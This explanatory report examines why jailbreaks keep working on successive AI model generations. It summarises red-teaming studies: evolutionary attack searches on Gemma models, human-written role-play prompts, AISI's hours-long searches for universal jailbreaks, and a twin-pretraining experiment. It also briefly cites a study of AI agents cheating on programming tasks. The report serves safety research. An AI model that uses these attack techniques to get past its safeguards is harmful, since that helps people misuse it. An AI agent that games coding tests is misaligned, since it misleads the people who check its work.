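# Why jailbreak vulnerabilities persist from one AI model generation to the next

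## How a new model is built and what it keeps from the last one

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained further to answer users and to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack. A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from giving such harmful help, whether the developer trains it into the model or places it around the model. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give that help despite its safeguards. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) lists several kinds, including wrapping the request in a role-play, translating it into a language with little training text, spelling it in an unusual encoding and appending a string of odd characters.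 A safeguard vulnerability is the weakness that a jailbreak exploits, which is that the safeguard fails on a certain kind of input.

Developers know about many of these weaknesses, and they release new models often, so they have had many chances to remove them. Yet familiar kinds of attack still often work on new models. How developers build a new model, and which parts of the old one they reuse, may help explain why.

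### What counts as a new generation

A version is any model that a developer releases, and a generation is a version released as the successor to an earlier one. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (Ozer, Demir and Akbas, 2026), a study of agents that cheat on programming tasks, covers 44 versions from six model families, released between March 2025 and October 2026. That is more than two a month, not counting versions that the service the researchers used no longer offered. Some of these versions are not successors to others. Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models differ in size, so comparing a new small model with an old large one would confuse size with generation. Ozer and colleagues also stress that a new version is a separate model rather than an older stage of the previous one, and the closest human parallel they find is a series of birth cohorts from one lineage.

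How separate a new model is from its predecessor varies, though, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek offers examples of most cases. For V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek kept V3.1-Terminus's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model does) and trained them further to fit a new attention mechanism, according to the model card (DeepSeek, 2026). For V4, it pretrained two new networks from scratch, according to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its reasoning model R1 is closer to a sibling of V3 than a successor. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company trained R1 from V3's base model and reused part of V3's fine-tuning data. But V3 had itself learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

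Developers make smaller changes to a model without renaming it, so a test result needs a date as well as a model name. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an upgrade, which replaces the old version, from an update, which is a minor change within one version, and notes that OpenAI has made some updates without telling users. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026 and three days later replaced it with a corrected model under the same name (*Verbal tics in frontier language models*, 2026).

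### From raw text to chat model

Building a new model begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The result is a base model. It has not been trained to act as an assistant or to refuse requests, and it reproduces the patterns of its training text indiscriminately, including toxic ones, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. A pretraining run is one complete training of a base model. Two runs on the same data produce different networks because the starting weights and the order of the data depend on a random seed. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on that difference.

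Pretraining takes most of the time spent building a model. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the Allen Institute for AI needed about 56 days to train and evaluate the 32-billion-parameter version of its open model Olmo 3 Think, and about 47 of those days went into the base model. A developer that keeps the base model and repeats only the later stages saves most of that time, so it has a good reason to build several releases on one base.

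Developers who train a new model from scratch can still reuse work from earlier ones. DeepSeek trained its two V4 base models on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, but it kept V3's general layout, in which only some parts of the network work on each token, and V3's method of predicting several tokens at once. Developers can also reuse their text collections and filters. The training text can also include older models' writing. DeepSeek found that some of the web pages in V3's pretraining data contained many answers that OpenAI's models had written.

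Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals of harmful requests. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues reused the safety prompts of Tülu 3, an earlier open post-training recipe, and had DeepSeek's R1 write new answers to them. These prompts account for about 86,000 of the 2.25 million examples used to fine-tune the 32-billion-parameter model. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. The institute's previous model, OLMo 2, had already adopted Tülu 3's sequence of three training phases, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) documents.

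In the next stage, preference optimization, the model learns from comparisons between a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. In the older form of this training, people rank answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings, and training adjusts the chat model's weights to favor answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization uses no reward model and trains the chat model on the pairs themselves. *Large Language Models* (2026) explains the difference for newcomers. For Olmo 3 Think, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote the preferred answers, and a very small Alibaba model wrote the rejected ones. About 12,000 of the 200,000 prompts concerned safety.

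What counts as the better answer to a harmful request depends on the developer's safety policies, its written rules about what to refuse. Commercial developers repeatedly revise these policies, along with their preference data and reward models, and then retrain, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A new model in this cycle starts from the latest version of the old rules, along with their gaps.

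Reinforcement learning usually comes last. The model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For Olmo 3 Think, this stage used roughly 100,000 prompts covering mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no category for safety. A few safety prompts may have been included, because some of the chat prompts came from Tülu 3's fine-tuning set, which contains them. Ettinger and colleagues later extended the same run from 750 steps to 2,300 and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. Its score on their safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6. So a new version can refuse quite differently from the old one even when its developer has added no new safety data and changed no rule.

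Developers also replace whole parts of the training process. V4's post-training "largely mirrored" that of V3.2, but DeepSeek dropped the usual kind of reward model, which returns a single score, and instead had the model being trained grade answers against written criteria. It also replaced one reinforcement learning stage with distillation from specialist models, each trained for one field such as mathematics or coding.

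A developer may place external classifiers around the finished model. These are separate models that screen its inputs or outputs. They share no weights with the main model, so the developer can use an old classifier unchanged with a new model, or a new classifier with an old model. This complicates outside testing, because when an attack stops working through a company's service, a better classifier may be blocking it while the weakness in the model itself remains.

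Outsiders can seldom see which of these parts a developer reused. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining, and the average release met about nine. In 24 comparisons between a release and its predecessor in the same family, disclosure fell in 11 and rose in six. The paper cautions that the order of names in a family does not show that one model derives from another. DeepSeek's card for V3.2 lists "N/A" under "model dependencies", although V3.2 continues from V3.1's weights. Perhaps the company took the field to mean other developers' models.

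### How testers decide that an attack worked

A tester sends an attack to a model and passes the response to a judge, a person or model that decides whether the response is a refusal and whether it is harmful. The attack success rate is the share of attempts whose responses the judge labels harmful. The non-refusal rate is the share that the model does not refuse, whether or not the response is harmful. The two rates can differ widely because a model often answers a disguised request with something vague or useless. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, first counted every non-refusal as a success and later also required harmful content. The success rate for Google's Gemma 3 is 69% by the first count and 34% by the second. Judges also make mistakes. When Mitra had a larger model check 46 responses that the original judge had labeled harmful, the larger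 model agreed on 34.

Responses also vary between attempts, so Angell and colleagues collect ten for each attack. Their judge scores each response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). They call the mean of the ten scores the attack's strength and the highest score its success. Success is the measure that matters for an attacker who can try again. An attack that scores 1 once and 0 nine times has a strength of 0.1 but a success of 1.

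An attack transfers if it was found on one model and also works on another. Testers can measure transfer by replay, in which they take stored attacks found on an earlier version and run them against the new one unchanged. In adaptive search, they look for new attacks on the version under test, using its responses as feedback.

### Three levels of persistence

Saying that a weakness persists can mean that an exact prompt still works, that an attack technique still works, or only that some attack does. Replaying an exact prompt on the new version is enough to test whether it still works. An attack technique is a general way of disguising or framing a harmful request, and it persists if new prompts of the same kind succeed. Chang and colleagues use 1,212 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of test prompts. Each of the 1,212 wraps one of 300 harmful requests in one of 91 templates. A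 new version might refuse them all and still comply when a harmful request is put in a new template built on the same idea, such as role-play.

Finding out whether any attack still works requires adaptive search. A single success shows that one does, but a failed search may only have been too short or too weak. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls a jailbreak universal when its attack success rate exceeds 75% in at least one area of misuse. When testers find no universal jailbreak, the leaderboard sensibly reports the cost of the search as a lower bound on what a systematic attacker would probably have to spend.

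If a prompt that jailbroke the old model also works on the new one, then its technique still works in at least one case, and the new model is still vulnerable to some attack. The reverse does not hold, because a technique can still work after a particular prompt stops working, and a model can be vulnerable to some attack even if the old technique fails. Two models can also have different weaknesses, so the fact that both are vulnerable is poor evidence that the new one inherited anything. Evidence of inheritance has to come from particular prompts and techniques.

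### Four outcomes for one test

A test that a tester runs on both an old and a new version can end in four ways:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passed** | Safe on both | Regressed |
| **Old version failed** | Repaired | Persisting |

When a weakness is labeled "repaired", the developer may have fixed it, or a fresh pretraining run may have moved it by accident. Because responses vary between attempts, the tester has to decide beforehand how many harmful responses, out of how many attempts, count as a failure. With one attempt per version, chance alone will produce some apparent repairs and regressions.

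Overall failure rates can hide persisting failures and regressions. Suppose that out of 1,000 tests, 700 are safe on both versions, 150 are repaired, 100 persist and 50 regress (the numbers are invented). The failure rate falls from 25% to 15%, but 40% of the old version's failures remain, and a third of the new version's failures are new. A test set made up only of attacks that broke the old version cannot reveal regressions, because the old version passed none of those tests.

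A weakness may carry over into the next version in four main ways. The base model may contain it, if the developer reuses the weights or pretrains a new network on much the same text. Safety training may leave the same gaps each time, if the developer teaches successive models to refuse with the same data, objectives and order of steps. Distillation may pass a teacher model's weaknesses to its student along with its abilities. Finally, fixes may be too narrow, blocking the known prompts but not the technique behind them.

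## How much carries over: measurements across model versions

Only a handful of studies run the same tests on successive versions of a model, and their results seem to conflict. In some, newer models are harder to break, while in others they are no harder or even easier. The results differ partly because some studies kept the exact prompt fixed, others the technique, and others only the attacker's goal.

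### Exact prompts

The most direct measurement is Mitra's study of four generations of Google's open model Gemma, with 7, 9, 12 and 31 billion parameters from oldest to newest. Mitra ran an evolutionary search for attacks against each generation. The search starts from HarmBench's requests and mutates and recombines attacks in 200 rounds of 50, with a small Llama model judging every response. It sorts the attacks into a grid by strategy (six kinds, such as role-play or impersonating an authority), encoding (six options, including none) and category of harm, and keeps the best attack it finds for each cell. Mitra ran the search three times per generation with different random seeds, for a total of 12 searches, then replayed each stored collection, unchanged, on the other three generations, for a total of 36 replays.

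Mitra's switch from counting non-refusals to counting harmful responses, in the revision of November 2026, changed the results a great deal.

| | First version (no refusal) | Revision (harmful content) |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh search on Gemma 2 | 45.5% | 19.0% |
| Fresh search on Gemma 3 | 68.7% | 33.7% |
| Fresh search on Gemma 4 | 33.9% | 12.3% |
| Replay of other generations' attacks on Gemma 3 | 44–46% | at most 7.9% |
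| Replay of other generations' attacks on Gemma 4 | 14–18% | 1.4–2.8% |

The correction left the order of the three generations unchanged but overturned the finding about replay. Mitra estimates that the old count overstated success by a factor of 2 to 3 in the fresh searches and 6 to 16 in the replays. The first version had presented the 44–46% as a second line of evidence that Gemma 3 was a weak model, but most of those responses were neither refusals nor harmful. The problem was already partly visible in the first version, where HarmBench's plain requests, with no attack added, scored only 7 to 14 percentage points lower than the evolved attacks. So the old count was largely measuring how often the models answer HarmBench's requests at all.

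*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that counting non-refusals as successful jailbreaks can be misleading. The researchers collected GPT-4o mini's responses to jailbreak prompts, discarded those containing a refusal phrase and labeled 330 of the rest by hand. Their reported accuracy figures imply that only 73 of the 330 gave a complete answer to the harmful question. One published judging method labeled 72 of those 73 as successes, but it also labeled 233 of the others as successes.

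In the revised Gemma data, replay succeeded for between 1.4% and 7.9% of stored attacks, depending on the pair of generations. These percentages somewhat understate persistence, because the search keeps the best attack in each cell even if it fails, so the collections include attacks that never worked. The most informative collection is Gemma 3's, in which about 33.7% of attacks worked on Gemma 3 itself and no more than 2.8% worked on Gemma 4. So on average, at most one in twelve of the prompts that broke Gemma 3 also broke Gemma 4. The same calculation gives a much looser limit of roughly two in five from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, so a good share of Gemma 2's failures may have persisted.

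Prompts like these are at a disadvantage on any other model, since the search selected each one for its effect on a single target. Prompts that people write may depend less on one model's quirks. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, tested a fixed set of them at the data company Appen. Twenty-six professional red teamers (people who attack a system in order to find its weaknesses) wrote 726 prompts, half of them text only and half combining text with an image. The prompts seek help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behavior, and about a third use role-play. Ford and colleagues sent the whole set to four models and later to four newer ones, and annotators gave the responses 82,256 ratings on a five-point scale of harmfulness. The attack success rates were as follows:

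| Older and newer model | All prompts | With image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% |

These rates come from the paper's appendix, and the main text gives different ones for the older models. In the main text, attacks on GPT-4o succeed about 4% of the time with text prompts and 7% with prompts that include images, compared with 30% and 9% in the appendix. The appendix is almost certainly right. The paper states that attack success rose by 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen, which matches the appendix exactly if these changes are read as percentage points. The main text also describes GPT-4o as more vulnerable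 to text than to images, which is true only of the appendix figures.

It is harder to tell how much of the change is real. Seventeen people rated the older models' responses and twelve rated the newer ones', so part of the change may come from stricter or more lenient raters. In the paper's statistical model, the estimates for the newer models have standard errors about four times as large as those for the older ones, probably for this reason. But a general shift in strictness would have moved the rates for all four families in the same direction, and two rose while two fell. Rates changed by 11 to 18 points on prompts with images and by 2 to 8 points on text alone. The newer GPT and Claude models also refuse outright less often than the older ones, which may account for some of their rise. The two Pixtral models differ in size as well as age.

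Overall rates do not show whether the same prompts worked on both models of a pair. For Pixtral, at least 17% of the prompts must have worked on both, because 62% worked on one model and 55% on the other. For the other three families the overlap could be zero, though that is unlikely because the prompts were built on the same few ideas. The rates do show that a set of prompts written for the older models succeeds nearly as often on the newer ones, and sometimes more often.

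Scores on fixed tests that contain no jailbreaks also change from one generation to the next. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three generations each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma), using models with at most 12 billion parameters. Each model answered 200 questions from each of five benchmarks of truthfulness, bias and safety, under three different phrasings. Scores moved by an average of 8.0 percentage points, up or down, between adjacent generations, while a simple model of sampling noise predicts 2.2. About half of the changes (19 of 40) were for the worse, so a safety score from one generation is a poor guide to the next.

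Fan and colleagues tested the same Gemma 1, 2 and 3 chat models as Mitra. On a benchmark that asks a model whether it should refuse a given request, Gemma 2 scored 77.8% and Gemma 3 scored 77.0%. Under Mitra's search, however, Gemma 3 gave harmful answers to a much larger share of attacks than Gemma 2 did. The comparison is rough because Fan and colleagues ran compressed copies of the models and scored the benchmark with labels derived by rule. Still, a model can apparently remain about as good at identifying requests it should refuse while becoming easier to jailbreak.

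### Attack techniques

Mitra's fresh searches provide evidence about the second level of persistence. Each search uses the same strategies and encodings but can write new prompts for the model it is attacking. On Gemma 4, replayed attacks succeeded at most 2.8% of the time, while a fresh search succeeded 12.3% of the time. On Gemma 3, replayed attacks reached at most 7.9% and a fresh search reached 33.7%. Testing a new model only with old prompts therefore misses most of what these techniques can do to it.

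Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 in all three seeds, and worse than Gemma 4 too. The first version of the paper called the decline from Gemma 2 statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.030. The revision withdraws this and calls the result directional, because three runs per model are too few. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if every run on Gemma 3 is more successful than every run on Gemma 2, that split and its mirror image are equally extreme, so an exact two-sided test cannot give a p-value below 2/20, or 0.10. The runs on Gemma 2 also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.6 points around a mean of 19.0. The decline is probably real, given its size and consistency, but a few more seeds would have been worth running, since each search took only about four hours.

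Even with more seeds, the study could not separate the effect of a new generation from that of a larger model, because the models grew more than fourfold over the four generations. The revised count also depends more on the judge than the original did. In an audit of 52 responses for the first version, a larger judge agreed with the small one about refusals 96% of the time, but about harm only slightly more often than chance. Mitra was still right to switch to measuring harm, which matters more, but differences of a few points between generations mean little.

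Persistence also varied by the kind of request. Cybercrime was the largest weakness of the first three generations but nearly vanished in Gemma 4. Attacks seeking misinformation still succeeded 52.8% of the time on Gemma 4, the safest of the four. The larger judge classified only half of the sampled copyright responses as harmful. This casts doubt on what would have been the study's clearest case of persistence, its first version's finding that copyright attacks worked every time on all four generations.

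For commercial models, the longest series comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen with three automated attacks. One mutates templates that people wrote, and in the other two an attacker model keeps rewriting its prompt in light of the target's responses. The results go in both directions:

- Among the GPT-3.5 versions, the one from November 2023 resisted best, and its successor of January 2024 was weaker.
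- GPT-4's January 2024 version resisted all three attacks better than the other GPT-4 versions did. The next one, from April, was the weakest of the four against the template attack.
- The November 2024 version of GPT-4o was more resistant than the versions before it.
- Among Qwen's 7-billion-parameter models, newer versions were more resistant. At 32 billion parameters the newest version refused more plain harmful requests than its predecessors but held up worse under attack.

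The Llama results are harder to use because the comparison mixes chat models with base models, which aren't trained to refuse. Liu and colleagues conclude that upgraded models are no more robust than earlier ones in any of the three families, but that conclusion also covers tests of misclassification and of resistance to false answers, where newer versions often did worse. The jailbreak results alone show no steady trend, rather than a consistent lack of improvement. The researchers also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every week to catch minor updates, but only on classification tasks, so the effect of unannounced updates on jailbreaks remains unmeasured.

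Huang and colleagues got a more hopeful result. They applied 11 published attack methods to 60 harmful questions and tested four Llama and eight GPT models, counting only complete answers to the original question as successes. Success rates generally fell from older models to newer ones, most clearly within a family. They also noticed that small models can look safer than they are because they fail to follow a complicated attack and produce something useless. Insofar as older models are also less capable, the same effect should make them look too safe and understate the decline, which makes the decline more believable.

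Both studies may be right. Huang and colleagues describe one set of attack prompts, built in advance from methods developers could read about. Liu and colleagues' attacks generate new prompts for each target. A newer model could easily do better on the first test but not the second, and the Gemma replays show the same pattern. The studies' different definitions of success probably also explain some of the difference in their results.

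*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded about three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against its predecessor, Fable 5. The success rates were 8.19% and 2.72% under the same two families of attack, one that searches adaptively and one that relies on persuasion. Opus 4.8, which belongs to a different line, was at 5.76% under the same attacks. An attempt counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judges called the response harmful. All three rates are low, but the newest model, Fable 5.1, was the least robust. The study tested the two older models against four families of attack, and three adaptive or persuasive families produced 94% of the successes against Opus 4.8 and 97% of those against Fable 5.

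### Whether any attack works

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested as of its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but the effort needed to jailbreak them had changed. AISI measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that reliably extracts forbidden information about as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would give. For requests about biological misuse, that time rose from 10 minutes on one leading system to more than seven hours on another released six months later.

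AISI's testers used a publicly known weakness on the earlier system but had to develop a new attack for the later one. The public attack probably no longer worked on the later system, though that system could still be broken. AISI does not name either system, so they may not be successive versions from one developer. The tests also covered whole systems, including any external classifiers, so they do not measure how much the model itself improved.

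Seven hours is also close to the best case. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies (2025), a member of the AISI team, reports that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the gains mainly to developers' investment in particular areas of misuse, which would explain why they are so uneven. Safeguards were inconsistent even within a single area of misuse, where AISI got direct answers to some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

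Time is "a pretty rough metric", as Davies puts it, because it depends on who is attacking and what they already know. AISI's testers have also become more skilled over two years, so the rise from minutes to hours may understate how much the best safeguards improved.

The 2026 figures concern cyberattacks rather than biology. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI flagged for the test, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final configuration held.

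OpenAI searched much harder for jailbreaks in the next version. The model's system card, *GPT-5.6*, reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks, part of the company's most intensive safeguard testing up to then. AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's account of the card. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the reported attacks, but AISI expected that further searching would turn up similar ones.

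The figures of six hours for cyber misuse in 2026 and seven for biological misuse in 2025 come from different systems and different areas of misuse, so they don't establish a trend or show that the time has kept rising. Hours of expert work may also be becoming a less useful measure. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once an attacker has such a tool, the cost of computing matters more than an expert's time.

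How much persists depends on how broadly one defines the weakness. Prompts tuned to one model mostly fail on another, at least in the Gemma family, while a varied set of human-written prompts keeps much of its effectiveness. Techniques last longer than the prompts built on them, and their success rates rise about as often as they fall from one version to the next. AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, though experts now need hours rather than minutes to break the best-defended ones. These rates don't show whether a weakness was inherited or is a new one of the same kind. Gemma 3's failures, for example, may have little to do with Gemma 2. Tracing inheritance requires comparing models known to share a particular part, such as the base model.

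## Weaknesses inherited from the base model

Chang and colleagues did the post-training themselves to isolate what the base model contributes, so they knew exactly which parts any two of their models shared. They tested whether a second pretraining run on the same data, followed by the same safety training, would produce a model vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. When people blame pretraining for a weakness, they may mean the training text or the particular network that one run happened to produce, and this experiment separates the two.

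### The twin experiment

The starting point is DataDecide, a public collection of base models from the Allen Institute for AI. It covers 25 data recipes, which are different ways of selecting, filtering and mixing pretraining text. For each recipe, the institute pretrained three 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, changing only the random seed, giving 75 base models.

Chang and colleagues post-trained every base model with the same Tülu 3 recipe. They first used supervised fine-tuning on 866,138 examples, including 110,800 safety examples, and then direct preference optimization. They post-trained each base model twice, using two seeds that changed only the order of the examples, which produced 150 chat models. Two chat models built on the same base model are "twins", by analogy with identical twins.

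Each model answered each of 3,212 prompts 20 times, for about 9.6 million responses across all models. Every prompt wraps a harmful request in a jailbreak. They include the 1,212 HarmBench prompts and 2,000 from WildJailbreak, another public collection. The set excludes prompts that overlapped heavily with the training data, because a model might have memorized the right answer to those. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not, which gives every model a non-refusal rate on every prompt.

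A model's vulnerability profile is the full list of its rates. If two models have the same weak points, their profiles rise and fall together, even when one model is weaker overall. The researchers therefore compared profiles by their correlation, which is 1 when the profiles rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

### Correcting for noise

Twenty responses per prompt give only a rough estimate of a model's non-refusal rate. If the true rate is 50%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. So even the rates measured from two separate sets of responses by the same model would have a correlation below 1.

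To remove this effect, the researchers first measured how well each model agrees with itself. They split its 20 responses per prompt into two halves of ten and correlated the two resulting profiles. If that correlation is h, a standard formula estimates the reliability of the full set of 20:

ρ = 2h / (1 + h)

They then divided the raw correlation r between models A and B by the geometric mean of the two reliabilities:

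corrected r = r / √(ρ_A × ρ_B)

In one set of twelve models, for example, twins had a raw correlation of 0.930 and the reliabilities were around 0.945, so the corrected correlation is 0.984. For models from different runs on the same data, the correction raises the correlation from 0.767 to 0.811. Both figures rise by about 6%, so the correction doesn't create the difference between them. The researchers also trained the twelve models a second time from the same base models with the same post-training seeds, changing only how the work was spread over processors. The corrected correlation between each model and its copy averaged 0.9999, as expected if the correction works.

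### Which prompts break which models

The 150 models form 75 pairs of twins, 300 pairs that share a data recipe but not a run, and 10,800 pairs that share neither. In the table, a prompt "reliably breaks" a model if at least 90% of the model's responses to it are not refusals.

| | Same run (twins) | Same data, different run | Different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation of profiles | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
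| Of 100 prompts that reliably break one model, number that reliably break the other | 75 | 61 | 59 |
| Correlation of the two models' rankings of 91 templates | 0.980 | 0.741 | 0.713 |
| How often a template's lead of 10–20 points reverses on the other model | 2% | 25% | 27% |

Changing the run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The three kinds of pair rank in the same order in all 25 data recipes. The researchers predicted before the experiment that the data would matter at least as much as the run, so they are very unlikely to have steered the analysis toward this result.

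The paper's appendix implies that about 22% of all the prompts reliably break a typical model. If two models' weak points were unrelated, about 22 of the 100 prompts would carry over by chance. Between models trained on different data, 59 carry over, which is 37 more than chance. Having the same data adds two, for a total of 61, and having the same run adds another 14, for a total of 75.

Twins share only 75 of 100 reliable prompts, even though their profiles correlate at 0.984, because the cutoff for reliability is a 90% success rate. A prompt that gets through 92% of the time on one twin and 88% on the other counts as lost, though its success rate has hardly changed. In about 241,000 comparisons between twins, only one prompt reliably broke one twin and got through at most 10% of the time on the other. The same thing happened with about seven prompts per pair between models from different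 runs on the same data, and with about 13 when the data differed too. So a new run mostly makes a prompt somewhat more or less effective, and seldom makes a reliable jailbreak useless.

The best attack is less stable than these figures suggest. The most successful of HarmBench's 91 templates on one model was also the most successful on its twin in 67% of pairs, but on a model from another run of the same data in only 27%. Several templates may be nearly tied, and each one's score rests on between 5 and 24 prompts, so first place could change by chance. But near-ties can't be the whole explanation, because even when one template beat another by more than 20 points, the order reversed on a different run 9% of the time, compared with 0.05% for twins.

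Any two models agree partly because some templates work well against every model and some requests are easy to get past any model. Chang and colleagues estimated both effects for each model on the HarmBench prompts and subtracted them, leaving a measure of whether a particular template works unusually well with a particular request. On this measure, twins still correlate at 0.946, but models from different runs on the same data correlate at only 0.421, and models trained on different data at 0.365. This suggests that the general strengths of templates and requests are largely shared across models, while the specific pairings that work unusually well depend mostly on the training run.

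That pattern is distinctive enough to identify a run. Given one model's profile, the researchers could always pick out its twin among models from all 75 runs, and with only 50 random prompts they succeeded in 98% of attempts. They identified the data recipe of an unfamiliar run in only 24 of 50 cases. These success rates hold only when both models have had the same post-training, which limits the pattern's use to outsiders trying to tell whether a company has built a new release on an old base model.

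### How often models break

The data recipe accounts for an estimated 49% of the variance in how often models break, as distinct from which prompts break them. The pretraining run accounts for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares, based on models' average non-refusal rates, are too uncertain to show whether the recipe or the run matters more. The 95% interval for the recipe runs from 12% to 70%. With a second judge model, the estimates were 23% for the recipe and 49% for the run.

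When the researchers compared two data recipes using one model from each, the result contradicted the comparison of all six models per recipe 23% of the time. A single model's average typically lay 3.4 points from the long-run average for its recipe, so two models trained separately on the same recipe would typically differ by nearly 5 points through chance alone. If larger models vary similarly, a difference of a few points between successive generations may be weak evidence about the effect of the developer's changes.

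### Why the run matters and the seed does not

Pretraining runs with the same seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, can produce models whose weak points differ almost as much as those from runs with different seeds. Chang and colleagues repeated one of DataDecide's runs twice with the same seed, which took about four days each time on eight processors. Models built on the three versions of this run correlated at 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds and 0.985 for twins in the same comparison.

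Processors working in parallel don't always add numbers in the same order, which causes tiny rounding differences that grow over training. In a short test, runs with the same seed already differed after the first step. After a full repeat of training, the distance between the new weights and the original ones was 94% of the distance between runs with different seeds. Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order didn't make runs detectably more similar. A developer therefore can't reproduce a base model's weak points by following the same training instructions again, and carries them over only by keeping the weights.

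Chang and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity to find what models inherit from a run. Earlier work had found that a "refusal direction" in this activity separates harmful instructions from harmless ones. How far a prompt moves the activity in that direction is a rough measure of how strongly the model represents the prompt as something to refuse. In 12 trials, the researchers replaced one model's values, prompt by prompt, with those of a model from a different run on the same data. This closed about half of the gap in similarity between such pairs and twins. Assigning the values to the wrong prompts made the two profiles less alike than before. Runs therefore seem to differ to a large extent in which disguised requests their models represent as harmful, although the trials covered only one data recipe and one layer of the network.

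It would be useful to see these weak points in the base model before spending anything on post-training. An attempt to forecast them from measurements of the base models fell short of the accuracy threshold set in advance. For now, developers seem able to find a base model's weak points only by finishing its training and attacking the result.

### What a successor should inherit

An update built on the same base model should keep most of its predecessor's weak points. The twins are the extreme case, since they differ only in the order in which they saw the post-training examples. Real updates change more than that, so 0.984 is best read as an upper limit. Chang and colleagues found much less agreement between models of the same run when they changed the safety data. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that models fine-tuned from a released, already safety-trained model also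 tend to inherit its weaknesses.

A new pretraining run should change some of the weak points but leave many of them in place. The figure of 59 in 100 is probably too high for a real change of generation, because all 75 base models have the same size and architecture and saw the same amount of text. The Allen Institute's own OLMo 2 model of about the same size had similar post-training but a different architecture and much longer pretraining, and its average correlation with the 150 models was only 0.636.

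The Gemma replays in Mitra's study gave a far lower figure still, at most one in twelve from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, but they used prompts that a search had tuned to a single model. The twin experiment used prompts from public collections, and nobody selected them for their effect on any of the 150 models. The two Gemma models also differ in size, and Mitra counted only harmful responses. The two results are compatible if general-purpose prompts carry over much better than prompts tuned to one model.

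The finding that different data adds little may hold only for the sort of variation common among web collections. The 25 recipes draw mostly on text from the public web, and many are variations on one another. One recipe differs more, because it keeps only the 3% of documents that a classifier rated most educational. Its models correlate with those of other recipes at 0.647, compared with an average of 0.779. For this recipe, changing the data lowers agreement almost as much as changing the run does (0.146 against 0.179). A developer who moved to heavily filtered or largely synthetic text might therefore see weak points shift much more.

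The most serious limit on the experiment is model size. The largest models have 1 billion parameters, a small fraction of what leading commercial models have. The researchers also tested smaller models, and the drop in correlation with a new run was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. They had predicted that the drop would shrink steadily with size, but the two smaller sizes don't differ clearly, and three points so far below the frontier would be a poor basis for extrapolation anyway. Repeating the experiment at a larger size would take a lot of computing, because each recipe needs several complete pretraining runs. Each run at 7 billion parameters takes about 15,000 processor-hours, according to the paper.

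All the models also come from one family of base models and one post-training pipeline. The gap between twins and other pairs was nearly the same with a second set of safety data, as long as both models in a pair were trained on it, so the result doesn't depend on the particular examples in Tülu 3.

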